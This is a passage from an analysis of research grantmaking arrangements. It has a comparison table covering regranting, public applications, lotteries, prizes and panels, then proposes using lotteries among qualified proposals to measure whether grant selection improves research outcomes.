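| Arrangement | Speed | Cost of choosing | Openness to outsiders | Evidence of better research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
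| Regranting | Payment within a week of a recommendation, at best | About 7 hours per grant, plus a 5% charge | Low, since regrantors rely on their contacts | Selected successes, with no comparison group |
| Public applications | grantmaking.ai aimed to decide 15 days after its priority deadline | About 18 applications per grant | High for applicants, low for judges | No outcome data yet |
| Partial lotteries | – | Less time spent ranking, but perhaps more applications to read | High, once a proposal qualifies | No outcome data on research quality |
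| Criticism prizes | Months | About $350 in prizes per entry | High for entrants, low for judges | A corrected estimate at GiveWell, but no known effect on existential-risk grants |
| Citizens' panels | Months | At most €4,700 in fees per recipient in Austria | High for panel members | No outcome data |
| Government-backed funds | – | – | High for academics | No outcome data |

A lottery could supply some of the missing evidence, because chance would decide which qualified applicants got money. If grantmaking.ai had chosen its 33 grants by lot from the 91 endorsed proposals, it could have followed the other 58 applicants for comparison. If about 40 per cent of projects produce useful work, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 21 percentage points, so a single round could detect only a very large effect. Four rounds of the same size would halve the margin.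 A funder could also test whether reviewers can pick the best of the good proposals by letting them choose half the grants, drawing the rest by lot, and having judges assess the results without knowing how each grant was chosen.
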